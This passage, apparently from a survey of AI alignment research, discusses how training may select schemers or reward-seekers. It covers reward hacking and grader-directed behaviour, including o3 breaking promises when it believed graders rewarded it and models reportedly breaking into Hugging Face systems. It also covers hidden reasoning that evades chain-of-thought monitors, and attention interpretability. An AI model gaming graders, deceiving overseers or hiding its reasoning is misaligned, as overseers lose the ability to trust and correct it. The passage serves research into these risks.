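The *simplicity argument* relies on a preference for simple solutions instead of a count. If training favours solutions that take less information to specify, schemers have an advantage, because their goal can be whatever is simplest, while an honest model's goal has to match what the developers want. Under a standard assumption, each bit saved doubles a solution's prior probability, so a goal that is 10 bits shorter starts with an advantage of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1. But the preference applies to the whole network, and a schemer also needs machinery to work out, from its real goal, that it should do well on the training task. If that machinery takes 15 bits, the schemer is 5 bits longer overall, a disadvantage of 32 to 1. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates. Carlsmith suspected that the simpler goal saves few bits, since a network that already represents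 many concepts may need little extra information to adopt one of them as its goal.

### Selection among motives

Arguments from evolution, counting and simplicity leave out most of what training does, which is to reinforce some behaviours and not others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, focuses on this reinforcement. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, such as the tendency of Turner's robot to pick up rubbish. A pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to select it.

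Some patterns are *motivations*, which favour whatever actions the AI believes will bring about a particular result. A motivation can be as modest as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one. The essay uses the term only to help predict behaviour and does not claim that the network contains a component resembling a motivation or a belief.

The essay draws a diagram of causes and effects to find out which motivations training favours in an AI that learns to write code. The AI's reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model, a network trained to judge outputs. Suppose the developers want correct code. An AI that wants only this will do well, but some of the test cases contain mistakes, and an AI that is willing to satisfy those too will earn more. An AI that writes whatever the reward model scores highly will also earn more. When the reward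 is flawed, training favours other motivations over the intended one.

In this setting, three kinds of motivation earn the maximum:

- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something that directly causes it. The main example is a *reward-seeker*, which wants reward.
- *Schemers* want something that being selected would help them achieve, such as paperclips in the distant future, and pursue reward as a means.
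- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower drives, for example one for passing tests and another for pleasing the reward model, which together produce the best-paid behaviour.

These would behave very differently from one another after training. According to the essay, reward-seekers would keep responding to local incentives, which makes them somewhat easier to control, while schemers would try to gain power. A kludge might behave much as it did in training, or it might not act as if it had a goal at all, depending on its components.

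The other half of the model, which the essay calls an implicit *prior*, is everything besides reward that makes a pattern more or less likely. Much of it comes from pre-training. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever discovering some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, so they still act much as they did before. Anthropic has proposed a view of AI assistants, close to the simulator view, that gives pre-training even more importance. If the assistant is one of many characters the model can play, a forecast of its behaviour would start from that character's traits. Speed is also part of the prior. A reward-seeker can skip the reasoning by which a schemer concludes that reward is useful, and a habit that suits one situation may be faster than either. A schemer might even become a reward-seeker if its other ambitions never affect its behaviour in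 training and gradually disappear.

A simple formula shows how reward and prior combine. In the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread in a population, a type grows when it does better than average. If $p_i$ is a motive's share of influence over the AI's actions, $r_i$ is the reward it earns per step and $\bar r$ is the average over all motives, then

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p_i(t)}{p_j(t)} = \frac{p_i(0)}{p_j(0)}\, e^{(r_i - r_j)\,t}$$

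Suppose a reward-seeking motive earns a reward of 0.9 per step and the intended motive earns 0.8. If they start with equal influence, then after 50 steps the reward-seeking motive is $e^{0.1 \times 50} = e^5$, or about 148, times as influential. If pre-training instead makes the intended motive 1,000 times as influential at the start, it still leads by almost 7 to 1 after 50 steps, and the reward-seeking motive catches up around step 69. If a schemer also earns 0.9, the ratio between its influence and the reward-seeker's stays constant throughout training, because the exponent is zero.

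Real training follows this equation only loosely. A motive's reward changes as the model gets better at acting on it, and a motive that starts with very little influence may never produce an action that training could reinforce. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how much the starting point matters and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics. The equation contains a mild form of this, because each motive grows in proportion to its current share.

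The rewarded action alone also does not determine which motive training strengthens. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes training as reinforcing whichever motive produced the rewarded act. This is the idea behind *inoculation prompting*, in which developers change the instructions during training to permit a kind of cheating that the reward encourages. If the model then cheats because it is following instructions, training strengthens obedience instead of a desire for reward. But Puria warns that the method might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to environments with such instructions. The behaviour and the reward would be the same in both cases, and alignment researchers cannot yet predict which motive will be strengthened.

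The largest omission in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* may be reflection. Readers objected that a capable AI will think about its own motivations and may change them as a result. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, accepts that the original should have made this gap clearer. Another question from a reader was what happens if AIs keep learning after release. Selection would then continue, and a forecast would have to specify the moment it applied to.

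### Seeking reward and hacking it

In the selection model, an AI that wants reward is different from an AI that cheats, although people often confuse them. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as taking actions that the designers did not intend but that earn high reward, and *reward-seeking* as reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on the answer. A model can do either without the other.

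| | Reasons about what will earn reward | Does not reason about reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Unintended action** | A model writes the expected test answers straight into its code, having concluded that this will score higher | A game-playing agent steers its boat in circles to collect points |
| **Intended action** | A model considers the same trick but rejects it because a grader would probably notice | A model solves the coding task as asked |

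A developer who only looks for cheating will miss the reward-seeker that rejected the trick. It behaves well as long as it expects a competent grader to check its work, but Meinke expects it to behave worse when it predicts that graders are absent or easy to fool. It may also take actions that training never rewarded. Meinke gives the example of models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had surely not rewarded this, and Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores.

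Motives of this sort often appear in what models write while they reason. Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts on tests designed to bring out the behaviour. The models took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so written reasoning does not reveal every case. It also may not explain the model's actions. To find out whether a belief about the grader causes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes.

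### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, copies of a late version of o3 broke a promise in 87% or 9% of trials, depending on what they believed about the grader. The experiment followed a failed attempt to identify which authority a model tries to please. The team first trained models to believe that a single authority preferred some style of code. They then tested this method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known authority, and it could not identify that authority. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a preference in EU law, decided that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

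The solution was to describe two authorities who want opposite things. In one set of documents, the grader prefers a feature and the users reject it, and in the other set the preferences are swapped. Each authority's preference took about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, or roughly 10 million tokens. The documents described what the authorities reward and never how AI models behave, so that a model could not simply imitate an example. Most of the tests used matters of taste with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Let $a$ be how often a model's code has a feature when the model believes that the grader wants it and the other authority does not, and let $b$ be how often the code has it when the model believes the reverse. The measure that Højmark and colleagues use is the difference in log-odds:

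$$\Delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds keep the measure useful when a feature is almost always or almost never present, because a difference in percentages has little room to grow in those cases. For the promise-breaking rates, the formula gives about 4.2 for the late version of o3 and 0.7 for the earlier one, whose rates were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader wanted the task finished therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and by 2 in the earlier one.

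When the authorities' preferences conflicted, the method passed the check it had failed before. The team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version consistently sided with the authority it had learned to please. Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect to training it to please graders. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat.

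Two comparisons in the o3 results make the team's interpretation more convincing. First, the model's preferences changed comparatively little over training when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law, so reinforcement learning had not just made o3 more responsive to documents in general. The second comparison is with the rate of broken promises before the models read any documents. The early version broke its promise much less often after reading either set, and the team suspects that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. The late version did so only when the documents described honesty as something the grader rewards. When they said that the leadership wanted honesty and the grader did not, it broke its promise about as often as before.

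The team makes claims only about coding tasks and treats reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, since a model could reason about graders when it writes code but never in conversation. The team also could not rule out that an unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one authority.

The pattern may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and did not find the effect. This is evidence against Meinke's view that models now become reward-seekers fairly reliably, though a null result on one model doesn't overturn a positive result on another. If only some training runs produce reward-seekers, a useful theory should explain why those runs do.

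### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The variety of training tasks may affect whether a model learns to think about what the scorer wants. If a model trains on a single game, a habit that suits the game will work as well as careful thought about the scorer, and will probably be quicker. With a thousand different tasks, each habit helps in only a few, so training rarely reinforces it. Thinking about the scorer helps in all of them, and each success makes the model more likely to think that way on the next task.

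*Physics of RL* turns this reasoning into a mathematical toy model. In this model, however unlikely reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety in training makes it dominant by the end. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. A comment on *Physics of RL* credits it with an idea missing from the behavioural selection model, that motives differ in how quickly they improve. Explicit thought about reward may be ineffective at first but still win, because it helps an AI find better strategies and apply them to new tasks.

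Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, moves from toy models to measurements on real ones. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for describing and separating the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait is any recognisable tendency, such as reasoning about graders. If developers know which pressure is spreading an unwanted trait, they can change the part of training responsible instead of penalising the behaviour wherever they notice it.

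If *Physics of RL* is right about variety, the varied training that worked on the CoinRun agents could make reward-seeking more common, because it weakens the narrow habits that compete with reward-seeking. Variety might also help explain the Olmo result, since the reinforcement learning of o3 and Olmo 3 may have differed in variety as well as in amount.

### How data shapes what a network becomes

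All these forecasts rank motives by the reward they earn and then appeal to a prior that nobody has measured. *Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers a way to measure part of that prior. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI alignment in *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that patterns in the training data shape the structures that form inside a network, and that these structures determine how it behaves on new inputs. Most alignment methods change only the data, or the feedback that serves the same purpose, so developers are trying to control behavior through internal structures they do not understand.

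There is some evidence for the first link. Small language models learn which word tends to follow which before they learn longer phrases, and they learn to match nested brackets later still. The theory describes this order in terms of volume. Imagine the loss as a landscape over all possible settings of the weights, where each solution sits at the bottom of a valley. In a wide valley, many slightly different settings work almost equally well. A quantity called the *local learning coefficient*, written $\lambda$, measures this, and is lower for wider valleys, which correspond to simpler solutions. Let $u$ and $v$ be two solutions with average losses $\ell(u)$ and $\ell(v)$. Leaving out smaller terms, the theory gives the odds of $u$ over $v$ after $n$ training examples as

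$$\log \frac{p_n(u)}{p_n(v)} \approx n\,\big[\ell(v) - \ell(u)\big] + \log n\,\big[\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)\big]$$

The accuracy term grows in proportion to $n$, while the simplicity term grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Suppose that $u$ is a simple solution with the wrong goal, $v$ is a complex one with the right goal, and $u$ has a loss 0.01 higher and a coefficient 10 lower than $v$. After 1,000 examples, the accuracy term is –10 and the simplicity term is about +69, so the simple, wrong solution is overwhelmingly favoured. Beyond about 9,100 examples, the right one is favoured instead. Data that specify the intended goal perfectly can therefore still lead to the wrong one if there are too few examples.

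This also gives the counting argument the measure it lacked, because a solution's weight depends on the volume of settings around it, not on how many goals someone can list. But the formula describes an idealised learner that tracks the probability of every possible setting. Gradient descent follows a single path and may not end at the setting to which this learner would assign the highest probability. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues regard the theory as a useful guide to real networks, based on experiments that are still mostly small.

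*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory from prediction to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret. It predicts that training will move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Agents trained in a small grid world developed this way, in sudden transitions where regret dropped and the coefficient rose. If training stops early, an agent may therefore end up with a simpler strategy than its reward was meant to teach, and more training may abruptly replace that strategy.

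When two solutions are equally accurate, the first term is zero and the simpler solution has an advantage that grows with $n$. In the replicator equation, by contrast, the ratio between two equally rewarded motives never changes. In principle, the theory could therefore predict whether training produces a reward-seeker or a schemer, which may behave identically throughout training and very differently after release. In practice, researchers estimate the coefficient around a particular set of trained weights, so to compare the two they would need a trained example of each and a way to tell which was which.

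## What attention layers show, from the equations to the trained heads

If a reward-seeker and a schemer with the same architecture behave identically in training but differently afterwards, the difference must be in their weights, which include the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers. The attention equations are the same whatever a network was trained for, so studying them alone cannot reveal the difference.

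In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether people who work on AI policy need to know these formulas. Yudkowsky recalls that two people at a conference in Washington asked him how transformers work. He was partway through explaining queries, keys and values when they told him they were AI programmers. They had been asking everyone there who claimed to work on AI policy, and nobody else had been able to answer. Yudkowsky found this a bit worrying. Still, he and Soares think policy workers probably don't need to be able to sketch the matrices. They would feel more optimistic if at least one person in a group of dozens could, since an important fact may turn up in such a detail. They do not discuss whether someone could find a goal in a trained matrix.

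Yudkowsky and Soares do think that some general facts about transformers matter. One is how much computation long texts require. A head compares each position with itself and every earlier one, so a text of $n$ tokens requires $n(n+1)/2$ scores. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000, so a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as much of this computation unless developers find a cleverer method. Another is that training a model and running it are separate phases. A treaty could treat the two differently, but its drafters should expect that a new algorithm might merge them. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention SwiGLU, a design for the feed-forward layers that came out of a kind of blind testing. The paper that introduced it credits its success to "divine benevolence". They think much of the value of knowing such details is in seeing how little anybody understands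 about modern AI.

### How much reasoning fits into one step

The architecture limits how much a model can work out before it writes the next token, and so how much it could plan without writing anything down. Each layer of a transformer takes its input from the layer below, at the same position or earlier ones. A chain of steps in which each depends on the one before can therefore be no longer than the number of layers, which is 96 in GPT-3, however long the text is. Each token the model writes is fed back in at the bottom layer, and the computation can continue for another 96 layers. Any longer chain has to pass through the written tokens, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits. A long serial argument must therefore leave something in the text, though not necessarily something a person could read.

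William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems that a certain class of very shallow circuits can solve. Under a widely held conjecture, these circuits cannot keep track of five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), they proved that writing down intermediate steps removes the limit. A transformer can track the cups if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the length of the list. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the length of the input, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

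These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, so they rule out less hidden planning than they may appear to. A network can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Combining 1,024 swaps this way takes only 10 rounds, which can fit in a model with dozens of layers.

Developers can also add depth with a *looped transformer*, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. This lengthens the chain of unwritten steps without adding weights. Simple versions tend to get worse after many loops because later passes overwrite correct partial results. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) fixes this with a learned connection that controls how much of each update is kept. The resulting model has only 7 million weights, solves 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, and keeps improving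 beyond 20,000 effective steps, none of them in words. Zhang's *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a different design, in which the model carries its final internal state over from each token to the next. With 32 layers in the recurrent part, the chain after 1,000 tokens would be 32,000 layers long, and it would not have to pass through the written tokens. Zhang notes that it has yet to be shown whether this improves reasoning.

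The issue became public in September 2026, after *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used looping, also called recurrent depth, in its model Astra. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI used the method for part of the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this figure, if correct, is reassuring because GPT-4 could do little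 in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning.

Pachocki also expected written reasoning to become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to architecture, and later evidence supports this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing when their base model has a lower *perplexity*. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average next-token loss, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of a strong link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier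 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The number of layers therefore sets a rough limit on how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be. Models may have been well below this limit, and better pre-training can bring them closer to it without any change in design. Two models with the same limit could still use their hidden reasoning to pursue opposite goals.

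### The two matrices that define a head

Each head has four matrices of trained weights, but they affect the rest of the network only through two products. The first product comes from writing out the comparison between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_q x_i)^\top (W_k x_j) = x_i^\top \, W_q^\top W_k \, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

The second comes from following the values to the head's output $h_i$, which the head adds to the residual stream:

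$$h_i = W_o \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_v x_j = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_o W_v$$

$W_{QK}$ is the query-key matrix, which sets where the head looks, and $W_{OV}$ is the output-value matrix, which sets what it copies.

The four original matrices are partly arbitrary. Doubling every number in $W_q$ and halving every number in $W_k$ changes neither the scores nor anything the network does. Infinitely many other changes have the same effect, so nobody can interpret an entry of $W_q$ on its own. Researchers study the products of the matrices because these changes leave them the same.

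A head also uses only a small part of what the residual stream holds. In the original transformer, each vector has 512 entries but a head's queries and keys have 64, so the head chooses positions using 64 numbers computed from each vector. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) uses this kind of narrowness to identify the signals that other parts of the network write into a token's vector and a head then reads.

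Anyone with the weights can calculate $x^\top W_{QK}\, y$ for any two vectors, including ones that no text has ever produced, but the result is informative only if they know what the vectors stand for.

### An induction head

The best-understood use of these matrices is the *induction head*, which continues repeated patterns. After text of the form "A B … A", it raises the probability that B comes next. It relies on another head in an earlier layer.

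The earlier head attends from each token to the one just before it, meaning that it gives that previous token a large attention weight. At B, it copies information about A into the residual stream, so the vector there represents both B as the current token and A as the previous one. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that contain A as the previous token. B has such a key, so most of the weight goes to B, and the output-value matrix copies B into the prediction.

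The same steps in symbols show what a researcher would check in the weights. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the vectors for the two tokens, and let the superscripts 1 and 2 mark the earlier head and the induction head. Leaving out the scaling, the score that the second A gives to B is

$$x_A^\top W_{QK}^{(2)}\big(x_B + W_{OV}^{(1)} x_A\big) = x_A^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} x_B + x_A^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_A$$

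The last term compares A with itself. If the product $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ gives large positive values when a token is compared with itself and small values otherwise, the network will continue any repeated pair, including nonsense pairs that never occurred in training. Suppose the scaled score is 6 for B and 0 for each of nine other positions. Since $e^6 \approx 403$, B gets $403/412 \approx 0.98$ of the attention weight.

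Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in toy models with two layers and no feed-forward parts. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, proposed that these heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions as it gets further into a text. Its evidence for this was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. The paper also found that the heads form in a short phase of training.

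Studying weights has worked well for induction heads. Researchers can state the algorithm, find it in the matrices and predict what it does with new text. But the algorithm doesn't steer towards any outcome. It would be equally useful for repeating a customer's name, a stolen password or a line from the model's own plan, so finding an induction head in a network gives no information about the network's goals. The algorithm is also unusually simple. Many researchers hoped to learn what other heads do from the attention weights alone, which are easy to record and display as a heat map over the text.

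### Whether attention weights explain an output

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the idea that the brightest words in an attention heat map are the reason for a model's answer. They studied text classification and question answering with recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and put a single attention layer on top. If attention explains an output, they reasoned, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, such as how much deleting a word changes the output. The attention weights often agreed only weakly with these measures. For each text, they also searched for very different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and they frequently found some. For one negative film review, two quite different sets of weights produced the same verdict.

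In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, whereas a real network has to produce its weights by one procedure that works for all texts. So they trained complete networks to copy the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This was harder than choosing weights for one text at a time, though how much harder varied between datasets. They then gave the weights from both kinds of network to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation, and the original weights helped it more. On some datasets, a network that gave every word the same weight did about as well as one that had learned its weights. The task didn't require learned attention there, so those datasets could not show whether attention explains anything.

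Jain and Wallace were right that an attention heat map does not prove what caused an output. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights can nonetheless carry information about the task, and argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. In transformers, the weights can also mislead because $a_{ij}$ does not measure the length of the vector it multiplies. If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose copied vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to one whose vector has length 10, the first contributes 0.09 and the second contributes 1. After a few layers, the vector at a word's position also contains information from many other words.

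Researchers have since relied less on visualising attention and more on intervening on individual heads, a shift that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces. Changing a head can show that it matters for a result, but does not by itself explain why the head attended to one position and not another.

### Explaining attention by features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a method for answering that question in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their earlier diagrams of the model's computation had treated the attention weights as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", such a diagram showed that the model predicted "Sally" because it had attended to the earlier "Sally". The team did not consider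 this a useful explanation.

The new method starts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called *features*, stand for something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Because a score depends on the query-side vector and the key-side vector in a linear way, it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

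$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{f}\sum_{g} \alpha_f\, \beta_g\, \big(d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g\big)$$

Here $d_f$ and $d_g$ are the directions of two features, $\alpha_f$ is the strength of the first at the query position, and $\beta_g$ is the strength of the second at the key position. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and the number in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The full formula also has terms for a bias and for what the autoencoder failed to capture. Researchers can then rank the pairs by size and look at what the features in the top pairs stand for. A second calculation estimates how much each head contributes to each link between features, so they know which heads to examine.

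In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads favoured names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the team weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where it entered the query-key calculation of a selected group of heads, about 3–10% of them. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The team probably needed so many heads because others compensate when some stop attending. When the team held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough. This compensation would complicate any experiment that removes a single head, since a head can matter even if the output stays the same without it.

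Another test used a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that selected the answer attended to positions with a "correct answer" feature, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The team could change the model's choice by weakening this feature on option B and adding it to a wrong option. It remained mostly unclear how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct. The feature seemed to depend on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but the team could not see the rest because the autoencoder had not captured some of the terms involved.

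Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study why Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when the question says red. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others did so when they clashed. When the researchers replaced the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query-side input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to recall the right colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model first works out the total.

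These findings are causal, so they are stronger evidence than heat maps, but each covers only a single prompt. The team expects the heads to do other things on other texts, and labels them only by their role in the example. The method is also limited because it explains scores one position at a time, while the softmax makes the attention each position receives depend on the scores of the others. A token might receive little attention only because another token scored higher, and the researchers still have to search for such cases by hand.

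### The same heads on ordinary text

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied individual attention heads across the whole range of text a model processes. Their interactive tool, also called HeadVis, shows where a head attends in many examples and which pairs of features are responsible. They applied it mainly to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

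The account of induction heads held up well, though some heads turned out to match by meaning or sound instead of by exact token. In a rhyming text, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because a feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line matched a feature for a line break that follows such a sound. The copying part worked exactly as in the simple case.

Other heads did more than one job. An earlier study had identified a head that helps the model keep track of the width of a line of text. In HeadVis, the same head also joined the pieces of long words that are split into several tokens, and of years, which are split into two (1776 becomes "1" and "776"). The features involved in joining years suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested all of them, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. Neither the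 attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed that limit. The limit is trivial, but it shows that an accurate description of a mechanism, well supported by examples, can still fail on untested inputs.

The head that selects multiple-choice answers also has a broader role. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. The researchers' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced because they lack a description precise enough to test against every example.

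The hardest case was a head that attended mostly between places and people. After some experiments, the researchers suspected that it picks out the item that does not belong. They generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one was actually foreign. The country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The matrices showed the same pattern. In the residual stream, a country's vector is somewhat similar in direction to the vectors of its own cities (an average cosine similarity of +0.17, on a scale from –1 to 1). After the query and key matrices transform the vectors, the similarity is –0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for foreign ones.

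But many ordinary examples did not fit. In one, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A heat map would have shown only a link to a meaningless word, and the researchers needed the features to see that the link was about a country. Luger and colleagues still believe they have found only part of what this head does.

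### What the other layers contribute

Luger and colleagues contrast these difficulties with the progress on feed-forward layers. A unit in a feed-forward layer can write in only one direction, and researchers can train an imperfect but useful replacement layer whose units are individually easier to interpret. Nobody knows how to do the same for attention. One head can do several unrelated jobs, and a single job may be spread over several heads, although Luger and colleagues have no confirmed example of the latter in a real language model. Even a head with a single job may compare vectors in too many dimensions at once for anyone to describe it simply.

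The feed-forward layers are also larger than the attention layers. In the original transformer, the attention matrices in a layer have $4d^2$ weights, where $d$ is the length of the residual-stream vector, and the feed-forward matrices have $8d^2$. An investigation limited to queries, keys and values would therefore leave out most of the network, including layers that help to compute the features the heads depend on. In the multiple-choice experiment, for example, the heads that selected option B depended on a "correct answer" feature, and they switched to a wrong option when the researchers moved the feature there. If training had taught a model to mark the answer that its grader prefers, or one that would mislead the user, the same heads could pass that answer on.

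Studying attention could still help an investigator look for a model's goals. If a coding model's choices depend on information about its grader, that information has to reach the position where the model writes its code, and in a transformer only attention can move it there. Finding the heads responsible would show that the information arrives and where it came from. To learn whether the model uses it to please the grader or just to follow the instructions, the investigator would have to trace what later layers do with it. Attention can also do more than move information. Researchers have constructed attention matrices that carry out steps of gradient descent, and have found heads in a chess network that carry information about later moves.

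## Attention matrices that carry out an optimisation

The clearest case of researchers reading an objective from query, key and value matrices comes from small transformers that predict sequences of numbers. Their attention layers carry out gradient descent on a simple model of the input sequence, without changing the network's own weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) found this in networks trained specifically to solve regression problems. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) found it in networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, and called the process a mesa-optimiser, a term from Hubinger and colleagues.

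### One attention layer as one step of learning

Suppose that each number in a sequence is the previous one times a fixed multiplier, and that the multiplier differs between sequences. In 1, 2, 4 it is 2, and in 1, 3, 9 it is 3. No single multiplier suits every sequence, so a network cannot store the right one in its weights and has to estimate it from the numbers so far. In the experiments, each item $s_t$ is a list of numbers and the multiplier is a matrix. A standard way to estimate it is to look for the matrix $\Phi$ that gives the smallest squared error on the steps already seen:

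$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=2}^{t} \lVert s_{j} - \Phi s_{j-1} \rVert^2$$

One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes a starting guess $\Phi_0$ to $\Phi_0 - \eta \nabla L_t(\Phi_0)$. Multiplying the result by $s_t$ gives a prediction of the next item.

Proposition 1 of the 2023 paper states that a single attention head can do all of this if it leaves out the softmax and uses each query-key score directly as the attention weight, which is called *linear attention*. The vector at each position $j$ needs three parts: a first prediction $\Phi_0 s_j$, the current item $s_j$ and the previous item $s_{j-1}$. The two matrix products that define the head are then

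$$W_{QK} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \eta I & -\eta \Phi_0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Because of the single $I$ in $W_{QK}$, the score between the present position $t$ and position $j$ is the dot product of $s_t$ with $s_{j-1}$. The top row of $W_{OV}$ copies $\eta(s_j - \Phi_0 s_{j-1})$, which is the error of the starting guess at position $j$, multiplied by the step size. The head adds up the copied errors, each weighted by its score:

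$$\sum_{j=2}^{t} \eta\,(s_j - \Phi_0 s_{j-1})\,(s_{j-1} \cdot s_t) = -\eta\, \nabla L_t(\Phi_0)\, s_t$$

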